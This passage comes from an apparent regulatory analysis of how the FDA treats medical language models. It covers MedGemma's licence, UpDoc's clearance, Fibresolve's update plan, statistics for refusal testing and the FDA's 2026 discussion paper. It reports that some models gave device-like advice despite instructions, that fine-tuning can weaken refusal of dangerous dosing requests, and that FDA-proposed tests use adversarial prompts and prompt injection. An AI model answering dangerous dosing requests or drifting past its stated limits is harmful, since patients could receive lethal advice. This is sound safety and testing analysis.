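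The licence also incorporates Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, attempts to get around safety filters, and deliberately driving the model into behaviour that the policy bans. The last two prohibitions depend on the developer's intent. If a company trains MedGemma on ordinary clinical dialogues and its refusals weaken as a side effect, the company has attempted neither, and the licence does not require it to measure the loss. The policy also lists automated decisions that affect people's health care among its prohibited uses. A broad reading would rule out an insulin calculator, but the item appears under a heading about content intended to mislead, so the ban may be narrower.

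These terms divide duties and costs between Google and its licensees. They do not bind the FDA, which applies its own test of who is a manufacturer.

### When a model becomes a device

That test starts from intended use. Google offers MedGemma to developers, tells them not to use the model's answers directly in care and leaves the choice of medical purpose to them. But on its overview page, *MedGemma*, Google suggests that developers might adapt the model for patient interviewing, triage and clinical decision support, and the FDA can consider a product's design and distribution as well as its disclaimers. Still, suggesting what developers might build is different from offering a finished product to a doctor or a patient, so Google probably has the stronger argument.

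A fine-tuned model becomes a medical device when someone offers it for a medical purpose, for example by putting it in an app and telling patients that it will advise them on doses. A researcher can tune MedGemma on conversations about medicines and publish its exam scores without making a device, even if the app uses the same weights.

Some software for a medical purpose is still not a device, because Congress excluded certain tools for health professionals in the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency explains how it reads the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. To escape the definition of a device, software must meet all four of these criteria:

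- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns of repeated measurements.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

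Small differences in the input can determine whether software is a device. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but continuous glucose monitor readings form a pattern, and software that analyses that pattern is a device.

The intended user matters even more. Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers meets the definition of a device, although under other policies the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk products. One of the FDA's examples is software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin from carbohydrates, blood glucose and planned activity. The hypothetical medicines assistant would also meet the definition.

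The FDA became more lenient toward clinicians' tools in January 2026. Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options fails the criterion on recommendations, which made it a device under the 2022 guidance, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. This policy, known as enforcement discretion, doesn't change the statute, and the agency could withdraw it.

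The FDA would apply this leniency to software that suggests one antibiotic after considering a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It would do the same for software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But it would regulate the cardiovascular software as a device if the software predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

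The requirement that clinicians can check the basis for the software's advice may be the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, what data the developer used and how the logic applies to the individual patient. A model can cite a guideline to support its advice, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the advice. The FDA also considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent decision, so software for time-critical decisions fails this requirement even if its explanations are good. None of the guidance's 32 examples of device software involves a language model.

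### Device-like advice without a device

The law regulates software according to the purpose its maker gives it, but a general-purpose model will respond to whatever users ask. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave a range of simulated clinical scenarios to two popular language models, neither of which had FDA authorisation. They told the models to stay within the FDA's criteria for non-device software, but the models readily gave device-like advice. This happened most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*.

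Emergencies are also where obeying the instruction would cause the most harmful over-refusal, because a model that kept to the FDA's criteria would have to withhold specific directions from someone dealing with a medical emergency.

The three researchers' 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, described such output in its abstract as a violation of the FDA's requirements. The published version's abstract does not make that claim. The later wording fits the law better, because a model's answers alone do not make its developer a device manufacturer.

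The experiment covered only two models, which newer ones have since replaced, and it did not measure how often clinicians receive such advice. Still, it shows that written instructions are a weak way to keep a model's output within the limits for non-device software. If a company sells clinicians a fine-tuned model as non-device software and relies on instructions to stop it from giving urgent directives, the model's compliance depends on its training, and further fine-tuning could weaken it. The product's answers would then become more device-like, while its stated purpose, and probably its legal status, stayed the same.

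Consumer chatbots raise a similar difficulty. Martin and Peile (2026), writing for a health law centre at Harvard, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health already includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral, and that the FDA should regulate it. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not fall under the agency's oversight. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted in the article, said that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example as administrative software, and that no one really wanted to be "the guinea pig".

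### What the FDA cleared

UpDoc's maker, also called UpDoc, did apply for clearance. It used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The FDA classes UpDoc as a drug dose calculator in its database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification*. The agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the device 85 days later, on 23 December.

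UpDoc's intended use is narrow. The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes a prescription product that gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions based on a plan their clinician has specified. The predicate, Hygieia's d-Nav System, also calculates the next insulin dose from glucose readings, which patients type into an app or transfer from a meter. UpDoc offers both options and also lets patients speak or chat with a component called the UpDoc Agent.

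The clinician selects the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the method of adjustment. The software calculates each new dose from those settings and what the patient reports. By default, it cannot raise or lower a dose by more than 20%, though the clinician may set a different limit.

UpDoc also collects symptoms, which the predicate does not. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol covers, the software follows the protocol, which may mean changing the dose. If the protocol does not cover the symptom, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This is in effect a refusal, but it is a fixed rule that fine-tuning a language model would not change.

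| Task | Who or what performs it | How a change of language model could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting doses, limits and symptom rules | The clinician | It could not |
| Collecting readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms | The patient, by keypad, linked meter, chat or voice | The model could misunderstand chat or speech |
| Calculating the next dose | Fixed software using the clinician's settings | Only through wrong or missing data |
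| Locking after an unlisted symptom | A fixed rule | The lock would fail if the model missed the symptom |
| Telling the patient the result | The app or the agent | The agent could misstate it if it writes its own replies |

The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests but did no clinical testing for the application. Neither its summary nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. The FDA names a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service" as parts of the cloud software but doesn't describe how either works.

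The claim that UpDoc contains a language model comes from the company. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced clearance on 25 June 2026 for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy for device makers, traces the claim to 2024, when a trade publication reported that UpDoc used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. One of the company's patents describes a language model that collects information and a separate algorithm that sets the dose. Neither the 2024 report nor the patent proves what the cleared version contains. Innolitics thought the June announcement might concern a newer clearance that the FDA had yet to publish.

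Along with the device, the FDA authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets the company make listed changes without a new submission. The plan covers default values and clinical definitions, new insulin products, additional dosing features, the user interface and new ways of entering data. (The FDA's reviewers refer to six categories but list these five.) Every change must pass all the software tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

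The authorised changes do not include replacing or retraining a language model. To do either, UpDoc would have to decide under the ordinary US rules on software changes whether to make a new submission. Some of the authorised changes could still affect how the model is used. For example, the interface category includes adding languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. An agent conversing in Mandarin has to recognise a patient's description of low blood sugar in that language, and may do so less reliably than in English.

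### Has the FDA authorised generative AI?

In September 2026, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the US health department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled device. The article went further, saying that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". It quoted UpDoc's chief executive and described the company as using agentic AI, but did not mention the company's clearance.

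Jamison's statement and UpDoc's claim can both be true if the FDA counts a device as generative only when the generated output performs the medical function. On that reading, the agency cleared a dose calculator and treated conversation as another way to enter data. This is an inference, because the FDA has not explained how it counts generative devices, but the clearance documents support it. They compare UpDoc's voice and chat with the predicate device's keypad, and they describe the dose calculation as governed by the clinician's settings.

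The article's broader statement is harder to defend because the FDA cleared the conversation component as part of the device. If that component runs on a language model, a regulated device does use generative AI. The company's "first" may therefore be accurate, but the clearance is not evidence that the FDA has found a language model safe to give medical advice, and the public record does not show that the agency examined one.

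### What remains when the model only talks

UpDoc's design removes much of the danger seen in medical fine-tunes. A patient who presses for twice the usual insulin will not get a larger dose from the calculator, even if the language model has become more compliant. According to Innolitics, the main remaining risk is that the model extracts the wrong facts or sends them to the wrong place.

Suppose a patient on 20 units reports a high morning reading and mentions in passing that they felt shaky and sweaty during the night, which can be a sign of low blood sugar. If the model records the symptoms, the protocol may lower the dose or the software may lock. If it records only the reading, the calculator could raise the dose to as much as 24 units under the default limit, even with the dosing software working as designed.

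A new version of the model could miss more of these remarks with no change in its refusal rate, so the manufacturer would need a different test from the one proposed for the medicines assistant. It could run the old and new versions on the same recorded conversations and count how many of the symptoms listed by a clinician each version missed. The conversations should include patients who contradict their own readings, because the fine-tuned model that Shen and colleagues tested appeared to handle such contradictions worse than its base model.

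Refusal also matters when patients ask about things outside the protocol, such as whether to take two tablets of another medicine after missing one. If the agent composes its own replies, it must decline such questions or redirect the patient, and an update could change how reliably it does so. If it can only select from approved replies, that risk is much smaller. It is unclear from the FDA's published documents which method UpDoc uses.

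This design works when a clinician can specify the decision in advance. Innolitics considers it suitable for dose calculators, step-by-step adjustment of a medicine, and reminders, but a poor fit for open-ended diagnosis, independent choice of therapy, and triage without fixed criteria for escalation. The medicines assistant could hand over some of its work, for example by looking up maximum doses in a table, but people would also ask it questions nobody had anticipated, and the model would have to decide whether to answer.

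In other products, the generated language is the medical function. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are developing tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiology report. The FDA has given these tools breakthrough designation, which offers faster review but is not authorisation. Limbic provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. A fixed rule could transfer a caller who mentions suicide to a person, but the treatment is what the model says during the rest of the call. According to MedTech Dive, Limbic is taking part in an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. Patients can therefore receive the therapy before the FDA has authorised it.

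## Fibresolve and the United States rules on software changes

UpDoc's change control plan does not cover its language model, so a change to the model would fall under the ordinary US test for whether a modified device needs a new 510(k). The update of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, is a published example of a change authorised in advance.

### When a change needs a new 510(k)

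A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), says when a manufacturer must submit a new 510(k). It must do so before making a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The possibility of a significant effect is enough, even if the manufacturer does not know whether the change has made the device less safe.

The FDA acknowledges that manufacturers sometimes interpret "significantly" differently from the agency, and explains its own interpretation in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). A manufacturer should first consider the purpose of the change. A change meant to improve clinical outcomes significantly or to reduce a known risk probably needs a new 510(k). For other changes, the manufacturer assesses how the change could affect safety and effectiveness, for better or worse,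 including any unintended effects. The FDA gives the example of an operating system upgrade that disturbs other software in the device.

The guidance turns this assessment into a flowchart, which comes down to four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, it does not need a new 510(k).
2. Does it only return the device to the specifications of the version most recently cleared? If so, it usually does not need one.
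3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared version does not already control, or call for a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, it needs one.
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications that are directly tied to the intended use? If so, it needs one.

If the answer to the last two questions is no, the manufacturer generally records its reasoning and releases the change without asking the FDA. The agency can inspect those records, but the manufacturer makes the initial decision. The threshold is lower for devices that went through premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk products. A change to one of these devices generally needs a new application if it affects safety or effectiveness at all.

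Few manufacturers reported retraining a model under these rules. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined 567 FDA authorisations, the latest from July 2023, covering 416 distinct AI devices. The FDA had authorised updated versions of 101 of these devices, but manufacturers reported retraining on new data for only six. Most updates added functions or marketing claims, such as extending a fracture detector from wrists to ankles and elbows. The number of retrained models was probably higher, because manufacturers reported unspecified model changes for 22 devices and the count excludes changes they made without a new submission.

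These figures are now out of date. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for managing model updates, that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. They also report that the models in devices on the market still generally do not learn while in use.

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why a retrained model needs testing on data from the hospital where it was first trained, as well as from the new one. They trained models on chest X-rays from one hospital to detect a collapsed lung, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 X-rays from another. The models' average AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose by 0.075 at the new hospital but fell by 0.176 at the original one.

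### Changes authorised in advance

Congress gave manufacturers an alternative in December 2022 by adding section 515C (§ 360e–4 in the U.S. Code) to the device statute. This section is the legal basis for PCCPs such as UpDoc's. The FDA can authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes. If the device was cleared through a 510(k), it must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements for each change. Other manufacturers can use only the original version as a predicate, so changes made under a plan do not automatically become the standard for new devices.

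The FDA issued its current, non-binding advice on writing a plan, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), describes the same three-part plan and worked examples as the FDA's December 2024 edition.

One of those examples is software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan would have these parts:

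- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. Here, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, while the share of unstable patients detected stays within a set margin of the original.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria, and a version that fails them cannot be released.
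- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then of all the changes together.

The testing must also cover parts of the device that the manufacturer did not mean to change. The FDA recommends checking that the new version still meets any specification the change might affect, and comparing it with both the original version and the most recent one. Comparing it only with the most recent version could miss a gradual decline. If each of five updates lowered performance by one percentage point, every update might pass, even though the device would now be five points worse than when the FDA examined it.

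A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and it generally cannot change the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. If the retrained alarm software turned out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise that ability, because its plan contained no methods for testing predictions. The maker of a tool that analyses skin lesions could plan to support more smartphone cameras, but not to turn a product for clinicians into one for patients.

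The FDA also wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan to improve the model as new data arrive would be too vague. The manufacturer usually needs a new submission to change the plan itself or to make a listed change without following the protocol. Releasing such a change without one would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which would allow the FDA to seek its seizure or a court order against its sale.

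### How Fibresolve's maker tested version 2

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, and if scans leave the diagnosis uncertain, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which is risky. The software gives doctors a yes-or-no result to help with the diagnosis before they decide on an invasive test.

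In 2024, the FDA authorised Fibresolve, together with a PCCP, through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no predicate. Section 515C does not mention the De Novo route, but the FDA relies on a separate part of the statute to authorise plans that way.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update under this plan. At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA, the manufacturer. Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the two models' results, but uses version 1 alone if any of the added information is missing. The FDA's guidance lists adding a patient's age as an example of a new input that a plan might cover.

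IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients whose data had supported the original authorisation, 83 of whom had IPF. The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of IPF cases detected) and specificity (the share of other patients correctly identified as not having IPF). Version 2 also had to pass a non-inferiority test, which rules out a loss in performance larger than a margin chosen in advance, here ten percentage points.

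| Measure | Original target | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 therefore passed. The two versions gave different results for only 10 of the 300 patients, and the published percentages imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. An 8-to-2 split could easily be chance (p is about 0.11). The paper reports a p-value of 1.00, but that test seems to compare how often each version indicated IPF, which was 63 times for both, rather than how often each was correct. On either calculation, the trial supports the claim that version 2 is not much worse, which is all the plan required, but does not establish that it is better.

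The margin was generous enough to allow a true loss of nearly ten points, which would reduce sensitivity from 41% to just above the 30% target. A large difference between the versions was also less likely to appear because version 2 ran version 1 for 29 patients with no lung-capacity measurement, and because IMVARIA reused the original patients. That reuse also means the comparison shows little about how version 2 would perform at hospitals with different patients or scanners.

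### Why this was an easy case

Fibresolve answers one yes-or-no question, so its result can be wrong only by missing a case of IPF or falsely indicating one. Sensitivity and specificity cover both errors. A medicines assistant can state the right dose and still do harm by recommending the drug for someone who should not take it, or by sounding too certain. A test that checks only the dose will miss both of these problems.

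IMVARIA also had an agreed standard for the right answer. Specialists from several disciplines agreed on each patient's diagnosis together, and in 94.7% of cases they had surgical tissue to examine. For a medicines assistant, clinicians would have to write the reference answers, which would differ by type of user.

Finally, IMVARIA controlled the model, so it could keep version 1 unchanged, run both versions on the same scans and decide when to release the new one. A company that builds on a hosted base model may not be able to do this.

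The devices in all six of the FDA's worked examples resemble Fibresolve in important ways. They analyse signals or images, help staff to capture images, or suggest ventilator settings, and none of them is conversational.

### Fine-tuning the medicines assistant again

Change A in the invented example was a second round of fine-tuning that made the medicines assistant more accurate but lowered its refusal rate from 95% to 90%.

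In the first case, the company has no plan and the 510(k) rules apply. The fine-tuning does more than fix a security flaw or restore an earlier specification, so the company must answer the question about risk. Evidence that fine-tuning on conversational data often weakens refusal is now strong enough that a careful manufacturer should answer yes and submit a new 510(k) before release. The company might also have to submit one because it intends the change to significantly improve clinical performance.

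A less careful company could reach a different answer without hiding anything. If its list of risks includes wrong doses but not answers to requests that the assistant should have declined, its assessment may show only an improvement. The company would then record that conclusion and release the new version. The FDA might not see the reasoning unless it inspected the company.

Suppose the FDA has authorised a plan that permits fine-tuning on new clinical dialogues and uses Fibresolve's criterion that accuracy must not fall by ten points or more. If accuracy rises from 82% to 86%, the new version passes. The recommendation to check unchanged specifications does not help if the company never made refusal a specification. The company could follow its plan exactly and release an assistant that answers twice as many dangerous requests as before.

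Including refusal in the plan solves this only if the criterion is strict enough. Suppose the company sends 440 dangerous requests to each version, and refusals drop from 418 (95%) to 396 (90%). The table shows the result under four possible criteria, using a one-sided 5% test, as IMVARIA did, and treating the two runs as independent.

| Refusal criterion in the plan | What the test shows | Result |
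|---|---|---|
| None | Accuracy rose | Pass |
| The refusal rate must be above 85% | It is above 87.6% | Pass |
| The fall must be less than 10 points | It is less than 7.9 points | Pass |
| The fall must be less than 5 points | It could be as much as 7.9 points | Fail |

This version would therefore pass under the margin that IMVARIA used for diagnosis. A ten-point margin may be tolerable for sensitivity when doctors treat the result as one piece of evidence among several. It is much too wide for a refusal rate of 95%, because a ten-point fall would triple the number of dangerous requests that the assistant answers.

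Afdideh and colleagues combine a minimum score with a comparison against a fixed earlier result. In their demonstration, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, had to detect at least 66% of cases. A retrained version detected 70.2%, which met the minimum. But this was 2.1 percentage points below the original model, more than the permitted 1.5, so the system sent it for clinical review. The thresholds were only illustrative, but a plan for the medicines assistant could apply the same two checks to refusal.

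The plan would also need a limit on over-refusal. The FDA already asks manufacturers how they will ensure that a gain in sensitivity does not cause an unacceptable loss of specificity. Refusing dangerous requests and answering legitimate ones involve a similar trade-off, so a reviewer could ask for both under the same principle.

### How many prompts a refusal test needs

The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will choose the sample size but does not prescribe a number. For a test that compares two refusal rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of prompts per version is

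n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would wrongly find a difference in 5% of comparisons between equally safe versions. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 95% and 90%, the company would need 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per version. With only 200 per version, it would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the fall.

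Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the new version answered some requests that the old one refused, and refused none that the old one answered, about 155 prompts would be enough. The new version would probably also refuse some requests that the old one answered, so the company would need more.

A plan would more naturally use a non-inferiority test, because failing to detect a fall in the refusal rate does not prove that the rate has not fallen. The number of prompts then depends on the margin, which is the size of the fall to be ruled out. If the true refusal rate stayed at 95%, a company using the same one-sided 5% test as IMVARIA would need about 235 prompts per version for an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of five percentage points, and about 1,470 for a fall of two.

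For the most dangerous requests, a company might decide to allow no failures, but a test with no failures does not show that the true failure rate is zero. If the model answers a fraction p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper 95% bound on p of about 3/n. After 440 prompts without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%. To claim a rate below one in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 prompts with no failures. If it divided 440 prompts equally among ten kinds of danger, the bound for a kind with no failures would be about 7%.

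All these numbers assume that the prompts are independent of one another and represent the dangerous requests that users will actually send. Test sets often fall short on both counts:

- Developers often make a large test set by rewording a small number of scenarios. If 440 prompts came from 44 scenarios, each worded in ten ways, and the results within a scenario were moderately correlated (0.5), the set would be only as informative as 80 independent prompts.
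- If most of the prompts are openly malicious, as in MedHarm, extra prompts of the same kind make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to confused patients.
- A set stops being representative once the company has trained or adjusted the model to pass it. The FDA asks how a manufacturer will prevent this when it uses test data repeatedly. The danger is greater for refusal than for CT scans, because a developer can easily teach a model to refuse a known list of requests.

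The calculations also assume that the grader grades every response correctly. A grader that wrongly marked 5% of refusals as answers would produce about as many false failures as the original assistant had real ones. Clinicians should therefore check a sample of the grades.

### Are the existing rules enough?

A good argument for the existing rules is that they already cover safety as well as accuracy. The regulation applies to any change that could significantly affect safety, and the 2017 guidance tells manufacturers to look for unintended effects. Section 515C allows the FDA to set performance requirements for planned changes. A reviewer who knows that fine-tuning can weaken refusal could therefore require a strict refusal criterion without new legislation. The criterion would apply to every new version, which would help because Cao and colleagues found differences between training runs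 even with the same data and method. If a version failed, the company could not release it under the plan.

This argument is convincing for the fall in change A. The problem there is a missing criterion, which either the company or the FDA could supply.

The main objection is that nobody can list in advance everything an assistant should and should not do. A plan can cover refusal of dangerous dosing requests because that is a known problem. But one of the medical models that Doshi tested did better than a general model on doses and worse on overconfidence. Such a change would have met a plan's criteria if they covered only accuracy, doses and refusal. Developers can add a criterion for overconfidence now that someone has measured it, but the list will always omit failures that nobody has looked for. Afdideh and colleagues make a related complaint that, for simpler models, regulators require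 monitoring and controlled updates without specifying which measures or thresholds to use.

Monitoring after release will catch some of what the tests miss, and the FDA asks manufacturers to say when they would return to an earlier version. But a patient who receives an answer the assistant should have withheld may not be harmed, or may never connect the harm with the answer. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because a decline is not in itself a reportable event. A company would have to search its own conversation records for answers the assistant should have withheld.

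The FDA could respond by keeping open-ended assistants out of the PCCP system. It wants planned changes to be specific and testable, and it could reasonably decide that fine-tuning a conversational model on new dialogues is neither. Each new version would then need its own 510(k). FDA reviewers could notice a missing test, but they would face the same problem of deciding what to test for. The extra reviews would also delay updates that make an assistant safer.

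It may be better to restrict the training as well as test the result. The FDA already asks which parts of a model the manufacturer will retrain and by what method. A plan could permit only a light LoRA run on a stated type of data, since Cao and colleagues found that adjusting all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did. It could also require new test prompts for each update, drawn from real conversations and written by clinicians who had no part in the training. The company would still miss some changes in behaviour, but it would have less reason to expect large ones.

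## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper and its proposed file on foundation models

The US rules on software changes assume that the manufacturer decides when its device changes, but a company that builds on someone else's base model may not have that control. The FDA listed this problem among its regulatory challenges in slides for an advisory meeting in November 2024. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper with 26 questions about medical devices that use generative AI. Some of the questions are about what should happen when a base developer changes its model.

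### A paper without legal force

The FDA describes *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper does not change policy or specify what evidence manufacturers must submit. The FDA also leaves open whether it could adopt the ideas under its existing legal powers or would need new ones.

Formal guidance may be years away. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and issued its main guidance years later. In the meantime the agency made policy case by case, and PCCPs appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them. The first firm evidence of how the FDA treats a change of base model may likewise come from an individual authorisation.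 Until then, a company facing change B in the invented example has to apply the ordinary 510(k) test.

### A grid for risk

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently the function acts, from giving general information, to telling the user what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision or alone. The other measures how serious the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin is high risk, even though the software only supplies information.

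The medicines assistant would fall near the insulin example, because a wrong dose can kill and patients often cannot check what the assistant tells them. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to a specific instruction does not make it less directive. The agency would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chat can start with general information and end in instructions.

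A change in which questions a device refuses to answer could therefore move it on the grid. An assistant that starts answering dosing questions it used to decline is giving more directive advice, although its stated purpose is the same. The manufacturer would then have a reason to redo its risk assessment. However, Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes.

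### An exam modelled on medical training

Reviewers have traditionally relied on testing a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. The FDA writes that the range for generative devices may be "too large for such testing to be practical", according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The agency is considering a method closer to how doctors are assessed, which doesn't involve testing them on every case they might see.

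The idea comes partly from academic proposals. Innolitics lists three that the FDA cites: a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), and papers by Patel and Blumenthal (2026) and by Freyer and colleagues (2025). The licensing proposals involve exams, supervised practice and later re-evaluation. The FDA's version of the exam is benchmarking, a large set of tests outside the clinic. Clinical confirmation then checks the device in real or realistic use, and monitoring continues after sale.

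Medical AI models have to be reassessed after each change to the base model as well as on a fixed schedule. A schedule is enough for doctors because a doctor is still the same person after passing an exam, but when a company replaces its base model, the old exam result applies to a different model. The FDA's ideas allow for both kinds of reassessment, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which lists a change to the underlying model among the events that could trigger new benchmarking.

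A manufacturer could sometimes obtain clinical confirmation without a prospective trial, either by using records of real patient inputs or by running the device alongside normal care without showing anyone its answers. The second method suits a chatbot poorly because patients cannot reply to answers they never see. Actors playing patients would be more useful for the medicines assistant. One could play the patient who has misread a label, and mention a second sedative only if the assistant asks.

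### How the tests treat refusal

The FDA proposes ten elements for benchmarking, and a manufacturer would use those that fit its device. The three safety elements are the most directly relevant to refusal. The examples in the last column apply them to the hypothetical medicines assistant.

| Element | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S.1: recognising danger and escalating | Spotting an emergency in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm | A patient has taken a double dose and feels drowsy |
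| S.2: staying within scope | Resisting manipulation and drift beyond the device's purpose, without over-refusal | A user asks for a lethal dose and says it is for a novel |
| S.3: expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | Avoiding false confidence | A patient asks how much more to take but has not named their other medicines |

Tests for S.2 would include adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation, long conversations that gradually leave the device's subject, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Over-refusal would also count as a failure, so a manufacturer could not pass by making the product refuse everything.

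S.2 would still miss some of the most dangerous requests if a manufacturer read it literally, because dangerous requests can be within scope. For example, a medicines assistant is meant to answer questions about doses, including those from a patient who has misread a label. S.1 or S.3 might cover that case, depending on how the manufacturer writes the tests. Testing dangerous dosing requests separately would be safer.

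The results for the two kinds of error also need to stay separate. Suppose a company tests S.2 with 200 dangerous requests and 200 legitimate ones. The old version answers 10 of the dangerous requests and refuses 30 of the legitimate ones. The new version answers 20 of the dangerous requests and refuses 20 of the legitimate ones. Both versions fail 40 times and score 90%, although the new one answers twice as many dangerous requests.

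The manufacturer would set the acceptance criteria before testing. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) criticises the FDA for not explaining how to construct them. This omission is serious for refusal, because the choice of margin decided whether the invented assistant passed after change A.

The FDA is more specific about who should judge the answers. Innolitics reports that judges, including language models, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. By that standard, the very low MedHarm score for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 would probably not count, because another OpenAI model graded it.

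### The finished device and the model inside it

The FDA would test "the final user-facing device" and not the base model alone. Wilson Sonsini explains that a device's performance also depends on its prompts, the documents it retrieves, its guardrails, the workflow around it and the user interface. Fine-tuning is a stronger reason to test the final device, because the MedHarm results showed that a base model's good score can badly mislead a reviewer about its fine-tuned medical versions.

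Testing only the finished device also has a weakness, because a filter can hide a drop in how often the underlying model refuses dangerous requests. Suppose the medicines assistant has a filter that stops nine in ten of the dangerous answers the model would otherwise give. If the model's refusal rate falls from 95% to 90%, the share of dangerous requests that the product answers rises from 0.5% to 1%, which doubles the risk to patients. By the formula used earlier for comparing two refusal rates, the company would need about 4,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, compared with about 430 if it tested the model with the filter switched off. A manufacturer should therefore test both the finished device and the model without its filter.

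### Changes that the manufacturer did not choose

The FDA recognises that a base model may influence a device's refusals, content policies, output format and version control, according to another law firm's analysis, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The manufacturer may have little information about these. The FDA also recognises that the base developer may start a change, according to the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

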